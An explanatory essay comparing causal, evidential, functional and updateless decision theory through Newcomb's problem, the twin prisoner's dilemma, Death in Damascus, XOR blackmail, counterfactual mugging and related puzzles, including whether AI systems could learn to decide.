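# Is there a best decision theory, and could AI systems learn how to decide instead?

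## What a decision theory is and where the main ones disagree

A decision theory is a rule that says which option an agent should choose, given its beliefs and goals. Formal versions date from the 1930s to the 1950s, when Frank Ramsey, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, and Leonard Savage worked out what it means to choose well under uncertainty. Two rules dominate the philosophical literature, causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT). Functional decision theory (FDT) and updateless decision theory (UDT) are newer, and their inventors had artificial intelligence in mind. All four give the same advice for most everyday choices, but they disagree in Newcomb-like problems, where the outcome depends on a prediction of what the agent will do, or on other agents who decide as it does. Each theory has cases that count against it, so philosophers and AI researchers still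 dispute whether any of them is best, and whether a machine could learn to decide without anyone choosing a theory for it.

All four theories start from credences and utilities. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Her credence in rain, which is how probable she thinks rain is on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.3. Her utilities, which are numbers for how much she values each outcome, are 10 for staying dry without an umbrella, 8 for carrying an umbrella she doesn't need, 6 for having an umbrella in the rain, and 0 for getting soaked. The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the outcome's probability. Carrying the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 8 = 7.4, and leaving it has an expected utility of 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 10 = 7, so she should carry it. If her credence in rain were 0.2, the expected utilities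 would be 7.6 and 8, and she should leave it at home.

This calculation is an algorithm, so a person or a machine could carry it out. Its inputs are the agent's credences, utilities, options and observations, and its output is one option. For each option, the agent works out how the world would look if she chose it and computes the expected utility of that imagined world. She then returns the option with the highest expected utility. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) put EDT, CDT and their own FDT into this form. According to them, the theories differ only in what the agent's model of the world must contain and how she uses it to construct the imagined world for each option. This makes no difference in the umbrella example, because the chance of rain is 0.3 whatever she carries.

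### Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Robert Nozick published the standard case where decision theories disagree in 1969. An agent faces an open box that contains $1,000 and a closed box that contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take only the closed box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already guessed what she will do, and put the million in the closed box if and only if the guess was that she would one-box. The agent knows all this except the guess. For simplicity, each dollar counts as one unit of utility.

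An agent who follows EDT supposes that she has done each act in turn and chooses the one with the highest expected utility. If she has taken one box, there is a 0.99 probability that the predictor foresaw it and filled the closed box, so the expected value is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If she has taken both, the closed box is full only if the predictor was wrong, so the expected value is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. Taking one box has the higher expected value, so she does that.

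An agent who follows CDT chooses the act whose effects have the highest expected utility. In Newcomb's problem, her choice cannot change whether the money is already in the closed box. Let q be her credence that the closed box is full. One-boxing is worth q × $1,000,000. Two-boxing is worth q × $1,001,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000, which simplifies to q × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is therefore worth $1,000 more for every value of q, so she takes both boxes. A friend who could see into the closed box would also advise her to take both, whether it was full or empty.

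The formulas differ in one place. In each, a is an act, x is what the agent has observed, o is a possible outcome and U(o) is the utility of that outcome. The agent picks the act with the largest sum.

| Theory | Expected utility of act a |
|---|---|
| EDT | Σ P(o ∣ a, x) × U(o) |
| CDT | Σ P(o ∣ do(a), x) × U(o) |

The bar means "given that". The "do" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation. To compute with do(a), the agent sets the act to a in her model, updates whatever the act causes, and leaves everything else unchanged. CDT therefore needs an extra input, a map of what causes what. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difference with an agent who can pick up either a $1 note or a $100 note, but not both. Given that she picked up the $1 note, she probably had a good reason, perhaps that a stranger nearby was paying $1,000 for $1 notes. But if she were simply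 to pick it up, with the world as it is, she would end up $99 poorer than if she had taken the $100 note.

An older way of writing CDT makes the role of q clearer. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, writes it as U(A) = Σ P(K) × u(A, K), where each K is a hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend on her act. Newcomb's problem requires only two hypotheses, that the closed box is full and that it is empty. The weight P(K) is the same for every act, which is all the two-boxer's argument requires. EDT in effect lets the weight change with the act.

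The conflict arises even if the predictor is barely better than a coin toss. If the predictor is right with probability R whichever act the agent takes, EDT favours taking one box when R × $1,000,000 exceeds (1 − R) × $1,000,000 + $1,000, which means when R is above 0.5005. The threshold is this low because the closed box may hold a thousand times as much as the open one. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) uses this threshold as the test for any realistic version of the problem.

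EDT, unlike CDT, cannot evaluate an act that the agent is certain she won't take, because doing so would require conditioning on an event of probability zero. If she is already certain that she will take both boxes, the expected value of taking one is undefined, and EDT leaves that option out. Yudkowsky and Soares, following the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, point out that an EDT agent with sufficiently extreme beliefs about herself can end up doing anything. The $990,000 and $11,000 above hold for an agent who gives both acts some chance.

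*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander 2026) gives a recent formal statement of EDT and CDT. Sjölander objects that decision theorists call the expectations in the usual formulas subjective, but use notation that doesn't separate the agent's picture of the world from the world itself. He writes a decision problem as a list of equations, each stating what causally determines one variable, and adds two variables for the agent, D for the decision theory she follows and M for her model of the situation. If D is EDT and her model is m, she chooses the act a that maximises E(U ∣ A = a; m), where E is the expected value. If D is CDT, she chooses the act a that maximises E(U(a); m), where U(a) is the utility that would result if an outside intervention set the act to a. Two agents who both follow CDT can therefore act differently because their models differ.

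In Sjölander's version of Newcomb's problem, the payoff is U = xA + z(1 − Y), where A is 1 if the agent takes both boxes, Y is 1 if the predictor expected her to, x is the small sum and z is the large one. The prediction came first, so A has no causal effect on Y, and a CDT agent always sees a gain of x from taking both boxes. But in his model the agent's decision theory, D, can affect Y, because a good predictor may pick up traces of how she decides in her eye movements or neural activity. EDT and CDT, as he defines them, both have the agent deliberate about A, whereas FDT has her deliberate about D.

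### Choosing an output, choosing a policy

FDT tells an agent to choose as if she were setting the output of her decision algorithm wherever that algorithm is run or predicted. In the notation of Yudkowsky and Soares, she picks the action a that maximises E(U ∣ do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)). P is her probability distribution, G is her map of what depends on what, and FDT(P, G, x) is the output of this same calculation on those inputs. The "do" is Pearl's operation again, but FDT applies it to the output of a computation, while CDT applies it to a bodily movement.

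Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with two pocket calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Both compute 6288 + 1048 and show 7336. Neither display causes the other, but nobody would imagine one showing a different sum while the other stayed the same, unless one had broken. Yudkowsky and Soares call this connection subjunctive dependence. A predictor who models the agent accurately is like the second calculator. When an FDT agent imagines her algorithm returning "two boxes", she must imagine the predictor's model of her returning it too, allowing for the predictor's 1% error rate. One-boxing is again worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000, so she takes one box.

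The figures match EDT's, but she reached them differently. EDT uses every correlation between the act and the rest of the world, while FDT uses only those that run through causation or a shared computation and ignores the rest as coincidence or common cause. This makes FDT's input harder to specify. An algorithm that returns "one box" could not have returned "two boxes" on the same inputs, any more than 6288 + 1048 could have been 7000, so the agent has to reason about something logically impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that no satisfying account of such reasoning exists, and they call constructing the map G perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. FDT is therefore a complete algorithm only for problems simple enough that somebody can draw the map by hand.

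UDT came first, in Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), which asks readers to imagine being an AI with access to its own source code, S. The AI receives a string X, which contains all its memories and sensory data, and must return a string Y. Dai treats the universe as a program that calls S, perhaps in several places. The AI considers each possible Y, estimates how the programs it cares about would run if S returned Y on input X, and returns the Y with the highest expected utility. It never explicitly updates its probabilities on X, which is why the theory is called "updateless". X only determines which calls to S the choice applies to.

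Dai soon found a fault in this first version and repaired it, and the result, UDT1.1, is what most people now mean by UDT. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) describes both versions. UDT1 computes an expected utility for each output, given the input it has received. UDT1.1 computes one for each complete mapping f from inputs to outputs, EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E), where E is a possible history of the world and M(f, E) is the probability of that history if the agent implements f. It finds the best mapping before looking at any input, then applies that mapping to the input that arrives. Such a mapping is a simple kind of policy. A policy in general gives the probability of each act in each situation, and this kind gives one act probability 1 in each situation. Under UDT1.1, an agent follows the policy that looked best before any observation was made.

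*Updateless Decision Theory*, an entry on LessWrong, the forum where Dai published the idea, gives a small example of the fault. Someone flips a coin, shows it to the agent and offers a choice of $10 or $20. A simulation works out what the agent would have said if the coin had landed the other way, and if the two answers differ, the agent gets nothing. Suppose a UDT1 agent sees heads and thinks there is a probability p that it would have said "$20" on tails. Saying "$20" is worth $20 × p, and saying "$10" is worth $10 × (1 − p). If p is below one third, the agent asks for $10, and it may well reason the same way on tails. A UDT1.1 agent instead compares the four possible policies. "Always $20" yields $20, "always $10" yields $10, and the two mixed policies yield nothing, so it asks for $20 whichever way the coin lands.

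*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) gives a general argument for choosing among policies. An agent who does so can always mimic one who conditions on her observations, because "respond to each observation in the way that then looks best" is itself a policy, but the second agent cannot always mimic the first. The argument shows that the best policy is at least as good as any other when judged before the agent makes her observations. It does not show that she should still judge policies from that earlier standpoint once she has made them, and critics of UDT dispute that she should.

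*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) describes FDT as a generalisation of UDT, and neither formula has the agent condition on what she has observed. In the published formula for FDT the agent picks an act, while in UDT1.1 she picks a policy. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they too prefer policies, and that the choice between acts and policies matters only in certain problems with several agents. The two theories differ more deeply over how to work out consequences. FDT uses CDT's method of cutting links in a map, while Dai's approach is closer to EDT. The LessWrong entry quotes Soares as saying that Dai hopes to get the consequences by ordinary conditioning, with probabilities that also cover uncertainty about logic and mathematics.

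### A prisoner's dilemma against a copy

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent plays against an exact copy of herself. They are in separate rooms and cannot communicate, and each cares only about her own payoff.

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | agent +1, copy +1 | agent −1, copy +2 |
| **Agent defects** | agent +2, copy −1 | agent 0, copy 0 |

A CDT agent with credence r that the copy will cooperate values cooperation at r × 1 + (1 − r) × (−1) = 2r − 1, and defection at r × 2 + (1 − r) × 0 = 2r. Defection is better by 1 whatever r is, so she defects. Her copy does the same, and both get 0. An EDT agent treats her own choice as evidence of what the copy chooses, so she expects +1 if she cooperates and 0 if she defects, and she cooperates. An FDT agent reasons that both players run the same algorithm, so either both get +1 or both get 0, and she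 cooperates too. A UDT agent also cooperates, because "cooperate" is the better policy to have running in both rooms.

David Lewis showed in 1979 that this game has exactly the same structure as Newcomb's problem. With these payoffs, defecting adds 1 to an agent's own score whatever the copy does, like taking the open box, and the copy's cooperation adds 2, like the money in the closed box. The uncertain prize is a thousand times the sure one in Newcomb's problem but only twice as large here, so the copy has to be more reliable than the predictor does. If the other player matches the agent's move with probability m, EDT favours cooperation only when 2m − 1 exceeds 2 − 2m, so m must be above 0.75.

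Newcomb's problem and the twin prisoner's dilemma can separate theories that look alike. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott et al., 2023) sorts decision theories into six by the kind of "if" the agent uses (evidential, causal or functional) and by whether she updates on her observations before choosing. An agent who follows the updateless version of CDT takes one box in Newcomb's problem but defects against her twin. Her policy can cause the prediction, because the predictor examines her before filling the box, but it has no effect on her twin's policy. Choosing among policies therefore accounts for only part of what people credit to UDT. The rest comes from how the agent treats correlations that causation does not explain.

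### Criterion of rightness and decision procedure

Two-boxers know that one-boxers tend to leave richer. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz (2018) discusses a variant in which both boxes are transparent. He grants that almost everyone who takes one box gets $1 million, while most who take both get $1,000. He still calls two-boxing the rational choice, because anyone facing those boxes is guaranteed $1,000 more by taking both. As he reads them, Yudkowsky and Soares judge a whole pattern of behaviour by how good it is for the agent. The two sides therefore disagree partly about whether a decision theory should evaluate the choice the agent now faces or the agent's whole pattern of behaviour.

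A criterion of rightness states what makes a choice rational, whether or not the agent reasons in those terms. A decision procedure is the steps an agent goes through to reach a choice. In a winning chess position, for example, a move is correct if it keeps the win. But a player with a minute on the clock would be foolish to apply that criterion directly, so she uses patterns and rules of thumb. Similarly, someone can hold that CDT is the true criterion without wanting to run the CDT calculation in her head or build it into a system.

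Newcomb's problem illustrates the gap. Suppose an engineer who accepts CDT as her criterion is programming a machine that will face the two boxes, and the predictor will inspect the machine before filling them. Her choice of program is now among the causes of the prediction, so under CDT a one-boxing program is worth $990,000 and a two-boxing program $11,000. She should install the one-boxing program, though she can consistently hold that the machine chooses wrongly when it leaves the $1,000 behind. If the predictor had inspected the machine before she began work, by the same criterion she should install the two-boxing program. Even for her, then, the best procedure depends on when she installs it.

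If we want a criterion of rational choice, the question "which decision theory is best?" is about what rationality consists in. Philosophers debate this using principles and test cases, and how much an algorithm earns is at most indirect evidence. The question may also have no answer, if there are no facts of that kind about rationality. If we want a procedure for making decisions, the question is closer to engineering. The best procedure may depend on which problems the agent will meet, what the predictors can see and how much computation is available, so these have to be specified. It need not contain a recognisable decision theory. A trained habit can also do best, and trained language models already tend to favour one side on these problems, although nobody built a theory into them.

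Yudkowsky and Soares do not separate the criterion of rational choice so sharply from the procedure for making choices. They call a procedure rational only if the best theory of action would endorse it, and they object that, by CDT's own standard, its followers should stop using it for future problems. Some defenders of CDT, including Joyce and Simon Burgess, accept that consequence and see nothing irrational in it. An argument from winnings is therefore directly relevant to which procedure to use, but it counts against CDT as a criterion only for someone who already agrees that a rational choice is one a successful procedure would make.

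## Problems on which each theory does badly

Newcomb's problem has not settled the dispute, because each side thinks its own answer is correct. Critics have therefore looked for cases in which a theory gives advice that even its supporters find hard to accept. Calling such advice a failure assumes some standard of success, and defenders often reject that standard, though they find this easier in some cases than in others.

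### CDT: choices that look wrong once made

In 1978 the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper published one of the first full statements of CDT, along with a case that is awkward for it, called Death in Damascus. A man in Damascus learns that Death is coming for him tomorrow. He can stay or flee to Aleppo, and he will survive only if he and Death are in different cities. Death chose a city yesterday by predicting where the man would be, and Death's predictions are always right. Suppose the man values his life at $1,000 and the journey costs $1.

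Let p be his credence that he will stay. Since he trusts the prediction, p is also his credence that Death will be in Damascus. Under CDT, staying is then worth $1,000 × (1 − p) and fleeing is worth $1,000 × p − $1. If he is certain he will stay, staying is worth nothing and fleeing is worth $999, so he should flee. If he is certain he will flee, staying is worth $1,000 and fleeing loses him $1, so he should stay. Whatever he decides, CDT then favours the other option. Philosophers call a choice ratifiable if it is still the best one once the agent is sure of making it, and neither of his choices is ratifiable. EDT, FDT and UDT avoid this problem. He dies in either city, so they recommend staying, which saves the dollar.

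Joyce defends CDT by replying that the man hasn't finished deliberating. His first inclination is evidence about where Death will be, so he should take it into account, revise the inclination and repeat this until it stops changing. With these numbers he stops at p = 0.5005, where both options are worth $499.50, and he may then choose either. This gives CDT an answer, but an odd one, because a man who is certain to die values each option at about half of what his life is worth.

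Death in Damascus is only a mild embarrassment, because the man has no good option. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) presents a similar case in which the agent can walk away. A seller offers two boxes, B1 and B2, at $1 each, and the buyer may take one box or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted what he would do and put $3 in each box that she expected him to leave. Her predictions are right 75% of the time, and they both know it.

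Let p0, p1 and p2 be the buyer's credences that the seller expected him to buy nothing, B1 or B2. They add up to 1. B1 contains money if she expected him to buy B2 or nothing, so his credence that it does is p0 + p2. For B2 it is p0 + p1. These two credences add up to 1 + p0, so at least one of them must be 0.5 or more. A 0.5 chance of $3 is worth $1.50, and the box costs $1, so under CDT the expected gain from buying that box is at least $0.50. The expected gain from buying nothing is zero, so a buyer who follows CDT buys a box.

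But whichever box he buys, there is a 75% chance that the seller predicted his choice and left that box empty. The box contains 0.25 × $3 = $0.75 on average, so he loses an average of $0.25. He will agree with this calculation once he has paid, because his purchase is then part of his evidence. An EDT agent does the calculation before she chooses, expects to lose $0.25 on any box she buys, and keeps her dollar. An FDT agent also declines to buy.

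The seller doesn't have to predict this accurately. If she is right only 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. The buyer still values at least one box at $1.05 or more, but the box he buys contains about $0.95 on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that any accuracy above 50% is enough if the seller adjusts the amount to match.

They also turn the expected loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale if the buyer pays her $0.20. He can't bind himself on Monday to refuse the boxes on Tuesday. Under CDT, he treats his future purchase like any other event, so on Monday he expects to buy a box and lose $0.25, and he pays the $0.20 to avoid that. He could have refused both offers and lost nothing. Offers that guarantee a loss to whoever accepts them are called a Dutch book,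 and some of the best-known arguments for maximising expected utility rest on avoiding Dutch books.

The buyer could gain $0.50 on average by tossing a coin to choose a box, if the seller can't predict the toss. But under CDT, tossing a coin is never strictly better than taking whichever box currently looks best, so a buyer can follow CDT and never toss one. The seller could also empty both boxes if she sees a coin. Tossing would then cause a loss, so a CDT buyer would choose a box without it. A computer program whose source code the seller has read may have no way to be unpredictable.

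Schwarz gives CDT's defenders a better answer to the Monday offer in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, where he discusses a puzzle by Arif Ahmed, a philosopher who defends EDT. The agent first faces a Newcomb problem with nothing in the open box and either $100 or nothing in the closed one. She then bets on whether the predictor got her choice right. Betting that he did wins her $25 or loses her $75, and betting that he didn't wins her $75 or loses her $25. CDT allows her to take one box and then bet on the predictor, so that she gains $125 if he expected one-boxing and loses $75 if he did not. If she had taken both boxes and bet against him, she would have been $50 better off in either case. The simplest argument for two-boxing rests on the principle that one should not choose an act that is sure to turn out worse than an alternative. Ahmed argues that any reason to accept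 this principle for single acts is also a reason to accept it for sequences. CDT violates it for sequences, so he concludes that CDT's defenders have no good reason to rely on it for single acts.

Schwarz replies that an agent controls only her present choice and should treat her later acts as she would treat another person's. Two prisoners who both defect would have done better if both had cooperated, but neither could bring that about alone. Similarly, the buyer on Monday can't make himself refuse on Tuesday, so paying $0.20 is the best he can do. Oesterheld and Conitzer grant that an agent's point of view can reasonably change over time, as it does in Newcomb's problem when the predictor inspects the agent, because after that she can't affect what is in the box. But nothing similar happens between Monday and Tuesday. The buyer's point of view changes only because CDT treats a present choice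 differently from a future one.

Schwarz's point doesn't help with the simple sale, where there is only one choice. A defender can say that a friend who could see inside the boxes would always tell the buyer to buy one, since at least one always contains $3. But the friend would have to say which box, and the buyer's own pick is probably empty. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest a repair that works. The buyer could use several sets of credences, including one on which B1 is probably empty and one on which B2 is, and judge each purchase by the set that makes it look worst. He would then decline both boxes. He would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, where taking both is $1,000 better whatever his credences. So the sale is decisive only against orthodox CDT, which requires a single set of credences and maximises expected utility.

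### EDT: paying for good news

David Lewis complained in 1981 that EDT "commends the ostrich as rational", because it favours acts for the news they bring as well as for what they cause. The traditional illustration is the smoking lesion. Susan enjoys smoking and believes that it doesn't cause cancer, and that the two are correlated only because a lesion tends to cause both. Suppose smoking has a utility of 10 for her, cancer has a utility of −1,000, and 20% of smokers and 2% of non-smokers get cancer. A simple EDT calculation values smoking at 10 − 0.2 × 1,000 = −190 and abstaining at −0.02 × 1,000 = −20. She would give up a harmless pleasure because abstaining is evidence that she doesn't have the lesion. Under CDT her chance of cancer is the same whatever she does, so smoking is better by 10.

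The usual reply is the "tickle defence", which Ahmed has developed in detail. The lesion most plausibly makes people smoke by giving them a craving, which Susan can notice before she decides. Suppose 25% of people with the craving get cancer, whether or not they smoke. Once Susan knows she has the craving, smoking is no further evidence that she will get cancer. Smoking is then worth 10 − 250 = −240 and abstaining is worth −250, so smoking is the better choice under EDT.

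This defence assumes that the lesion works only through Susan's desires and beliefs, and that she knows these well enough. If the lesion instead changed how she reasons, perhaps by making her more likely to follow one decision theory than another, she couldn't detect it by noticing a craving. Her choice would still be evidence about the lesion, so under EDT she should still abstain. But the case would then closely resemble Newcomb's problem, with the lesion in place of the prediction, and someone who one-boxes there can accept abstaining here. The smoking lesion therefore adds very little to the existing case against EDT.

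XOR blackmail, a case due to Soares and Fallenstein, is harder to answer. In one version, a woman hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. Her credence in the rumour is 0.01. An honest blackmailer who can predict her perfectly finds out whether it is true. He writes to ask her for $1,000, and explains that he sends this letter only if exactly one of two things holds: she has termites, or she will pay. ("XOR" is the logician's term for "one or the other but not both".)

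Once the letter arrives, paying implies that she has no termites and loses $1,000, while refusing implies that she has termites and loses $1,000,000. An EDT agent therefore pays, although paying has no effect on whether she has termites. A CDT agent refuses, because refusing saves $1,000 whether or not she has termites. An FDT agent also refuses, because refusing is the better policy before any letter comes. Someone who would pay has an expected loss of 0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $10,990. Someone who would refuse gets no letter and loses nothing if she has no termites, so her expected loss is only 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000.

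An evidentialist can reply that among people who get this letter, all who pay have sound houses and all who refuse have termites. She can add that an EDT agent would choose in advance to bind herself to refusing. EDT's advice changes when the letter arrives, but so does what the agent's choice is evidence of. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention XOR blackmail alongside Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, where EDT's advice changes similarly. An EDT agent would pay to commit herself to one-boxing before she sees the boxes, but takes both once she has seen them. Oesterheld and Conitzer think evidentialists can justify that change, because once the agent has looked, her choice gives her no further evidence about the contents.

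Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, argue that Lewis was right about EDT but chose the wrong case. One-boxing in Newcomb's problem can't be ostrich-like, because FDT also recommends it, for reasons unrelated to news. Their own case has no predictor. Kidnappers hold a man called John and toss a fair coin. They will release him unharmed if it lands heads and torture him if it lands tails. First they put him in a cell for two rounds, and in each round a light flashes. If the coin landed heads, the light is green with probability 0.9 and red with probability 0.1. If it landed tails, these probabilities are reversed. Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to rig the device so that it shows red in any later round. After each round, the kidnappers erase his memory of it. John is certain that he always makes the same choice when he sees red. He now sees red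 and doesn't know which round it is.

If John doesn't pay, the red light is not rigged, and his credence that they will torture him is 0.9. If he does pay, the two flashes must be either red then red, or green then red. In the first case, only the first flash is evidence, because he rigged the second, so his credence should be 0.9. In the second case, neither flash is rigged and they cancel out, so it should be 0.5. He doesn't know which case he is in, so he should average the two, weighted by their probabilities. If he gives green then red a probability of one quarter, his credence is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.8. A fall of 0.1 in the probability of torture is worth far more to him than a dollar or two, so EDT recommends paying. But the coin landed long ago, so paying can't change whether he will be tortured and only makes the signal less informative.

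Under both CDT and FDT, John should keep his money, since neither his payment nor the output of his decision procedure affects the coin. No later decision depends on the signal either. Isaacs and Levinstein contrast this with a version of Newcomb's problem in which the experimenters will reveal what is in the closed box unless the agent pays them $1. An EDT agent knows that she would take both boxes once she had seen inside, so she expects the closed box to be empty if she doesn't pay. She pays to stay ignorant and then one-boxes. Her payment is at least useful to her, because it stops her from later doing what she now thinks is a mistake.

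The argument about John depends on how he should reason about which round it is, and philosophers disagree about that. On one view, John learns only that he sees red at least once from "I see red now". Isaacs and Levinstein accept that their reasoning fails on this view, because paying would no longer lower his credence in torture. But suppose the device showed green, green, red wherever it would have shown green, and green, red, red wherever it would have shown red. John would be certain to see each colour at least once, so on this view he would learn nothing about the coin from the flashes, even though they plainly seem to be evidence about it.

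Ahmed suggested in 2021 that a truly ostrich-like theory would tell people to manipulate their beliefs directly, for instance by taking a pill that makes everything seem fine. EDT doesn't recommend such pills. Isaacs and Levinstein agree, but they think EDT's advice to John is a mistake whether or not we call it ostrich-like. They also accept that EDT would probably give better advice if it required choices to be ratifiable. But this requirement sometimes rules out every option, as it does for the man in Damascus.

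### FDT and UDT: paying for the sake of what did not happen

When an agent who follows UDT compares policies, she ignores what she has learned. Counterfactual mugging tests this most directly. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, he gives her $10,000, but only if he predicts that she would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails, so he explains all this and asks for the $100.

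Under CDT and EDT she refuses, because she knows the coin landed tails and paying gets her nothing. UDT compares the expected values of the two policies before the toss. Paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 and refusing is worth $0, so she pays. *Another attempt to explain UDT* describes her decision as affecting two universes, one where the coin lands heads and one where it lands tails. In this account the universes have equal weight, and learning that she is in the tails universe does not change the weights. FDT gives the same answer as UDT if its agents choose among policies.

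The best argument for paying is that almost anyone would sign a contract before the toss that committed her to pay. An agent who follows UDT gets the benefit of such a contract without signing one. If the predictor made the offer every day, she would soon be rich. But he makes it only once, and she has already lost the toss. A critic can accept that it would have been good to be the sort of person who pays and still see no reason to pay now.

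In 2019 William MacAskill, a philosopher at Oxford, published a case called Bomb, in which the stakes are much higher. An agent must take one of two open boxes, the left, which is free, or the right, which costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, put a bomb in the left box if she expected the agent to take the right one, and otherwise put nothing in it. Her predictions are wrong only once in a trillion trillion times. The agent can see a bomb in the left box, and a note from the predictor says that she expected the agent to take the right one. The agent is the last person in the universe, so nobody will ever learn from the agent's choice.

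In MacAskill's Bomb problem, an agent must take one of two boxes. The right box costs $100. The left box is free, but she can see a bomb in it that will kill her if she takes it. A predictor that errs once in 10²⁴ times put the bomb there because it predicted she would go right. FDT still tells her to go left, because an agent whose algorithm returns "left" almost never finds a bomb there. Judged in advance, going left has a 1 in 10²⁴ chance of killing her and going right almost certainly costs her $100, so going left is better unless she values her life at more than about $10²⁶. CDT and EDT tell her to pay the $100, because she can see the bomb. MacAskill thinks it is obvious that she should.

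Defenders of FDT reply that the case describes something that almost never happens to agents who go left, and that a theory should be judged on all the situations its followers might face. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* suggests thinking of these choices as a kind of cooperation with one's past self, rather than as ordinary decision theory. It argues that the recommendations stay the same but become easier to accept. This is probably the most attractive defence, since most people admire someone who keeps a costly promise. But the woman facing the bomb never made a promise, and a critic can ask why she should die for one she would have made.

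In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz makes the same objection with less exotic cases. Suppose that someone has done something that would ruin him if it came out, and a blackmailer wants $1 to keep quiet. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, though not infallible, and nothing like this will ever happen again. Under FDT, the victim should refuse, because blackmailers tend to leave alone people who would refuse. Schwarz thinks this is insane, since the victim is already being blackmailed and can no longer choose to avoid it. He admits that he can't prove this from premises that Yudkowsky and Soares would accept.

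Another of his cases, Procreation, relies on the link FDT draws between different people who run the same algorithm. A man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT's output were "don't", the man might never have existed, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. So under FDT he should have children. But he already exists, and a CDT agent in his place would stay childless and be much happier. A defender can reply that the man himself prefers a miserable life to none, and that "do" is the better output for his family as a whole. But the man would then be giving up his own happiness to make a decision his father has already made come out right.

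Schwarz also doubts that we need FDT to get its practical benefits. An agent who follows CDT will refuse to pay a blackmailer if she is proud enough to prefer ruining him to submitting. Twins who care about each other's prison sentences will cooperate under CDT too. If he were designing an agent for a world like ours, he would give it CDT and concern for others. This wouldn't secure every benefit of FDT, since the agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks such situations practically never come up.

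### Supposing that the algorithm returned something else

Strictly speaking, we often don't know what FDT recommends, though the objections so far assume that we do. An FDT agent has to suppose that a mathematical or logical falsehood is true, and nobody has a satisfactory account of such suppositions. Philosophers call statements about what would be the case if such a falsehood were true "counterpossibles". AI researchers more often call them "logical counterfactuals".

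If 6288 + 1048 were 7000 rather than 7336, then 336 would equal 0. Dividing by 336 gives 1 = 0, and multiplying by a million gives 1,000,000 = 0, so a box with a million dollars in it would be empty. Schwarz points out that mathematicians reason like this in proofs by contradiction, where they assume a falsehood and accept whatever follows. But everything follows from a mathematical falsehood. An FDT agent who reasoned this way from the false assumption "my algorithm returns two boxes" could conclude that the closed box would be empty, that it would be full, and that it would contain a round square.

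FDT therefore needs a way to suppose the falsehood without most of its consequences. But then the agent's credences may no longer obey the laws of probability. She supposes that her algorithm returns "two boxes" while remaining certain of the basic rules of arithmetic, which imply that it does not. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a theorem of Joyce's, which derives CDT from basic constraints on preference, can be adapted to FDT. Schwarz doubts this because the theorem assumes that the agent's probabilities remain coherent when she supposes an act.

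It is also unclear what else should change under the supposition, including whether FDT's output in other problems would be different too. If it would, FDT might recommend an act in one problem because of the benefits of a different act in another. Schwarz suggests an easier supposition, "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem", which is possible because some possible agents do choose A. He doesn't see why Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to suppose a mathematical falsehood. Their version has the advantage of applying directly to a predictor who runs the same calculation, without anyone having to say which differences between agents matter, but only if someone can say how the supposition works.

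A version of counterfactual mugging raises the same difficulty for UDT. The predictor uses a distant digit of π instead of a coin toss and asks for $100 if the digit is odd. An agent who hasn't calculated the digit assigns a probability of 0.5 to each outcome, so a policy of paying looks as good as it did with the coin. But if the digit is odd, there is no possible world in which it is even. One reader of *In defense of open minded UDT*, an essay on whether UDT agents should ever revise their starting probabilities, would pay in the coin version but leans towards never paying in this one.

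### What UDT leaves open

Wei Dai himself is no longer sure that UDT is on the right track. In 2023 he wrote that it had shown decision theory to be more puzzling than anyone had realised, and he listed problems that were still open when he mostly stopped working on the subject. One is the lack of a theory of logical counterfactuals. Another is that humans, unlike the agent in UDT, can't read their own source code, so it is unclear how they should work out which other agents' choices are correlated with theirs.

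Other problems on the list concern copies. Many people care about themselves in particular, not just about how the world goes. Suppose a machine will copy a man overnight, and in the morning each copy may take $1 for himself or give the other copy $100. In the evening the man wants both copies to be generous, but in the morning a copy that cares only about himself would rather take the dollar. UDT avoids this conflict by assuming that an agent's values concern whole histories of the world and never change with the agent's position in it. Dai doesn't know what to say to agents who value things differently, as humans seem to. UDT also turns questions such as "which round is John probably in?" into questions about how much John cares about each possibility. Dai isn't sure that this is right, or where the preferences come from.

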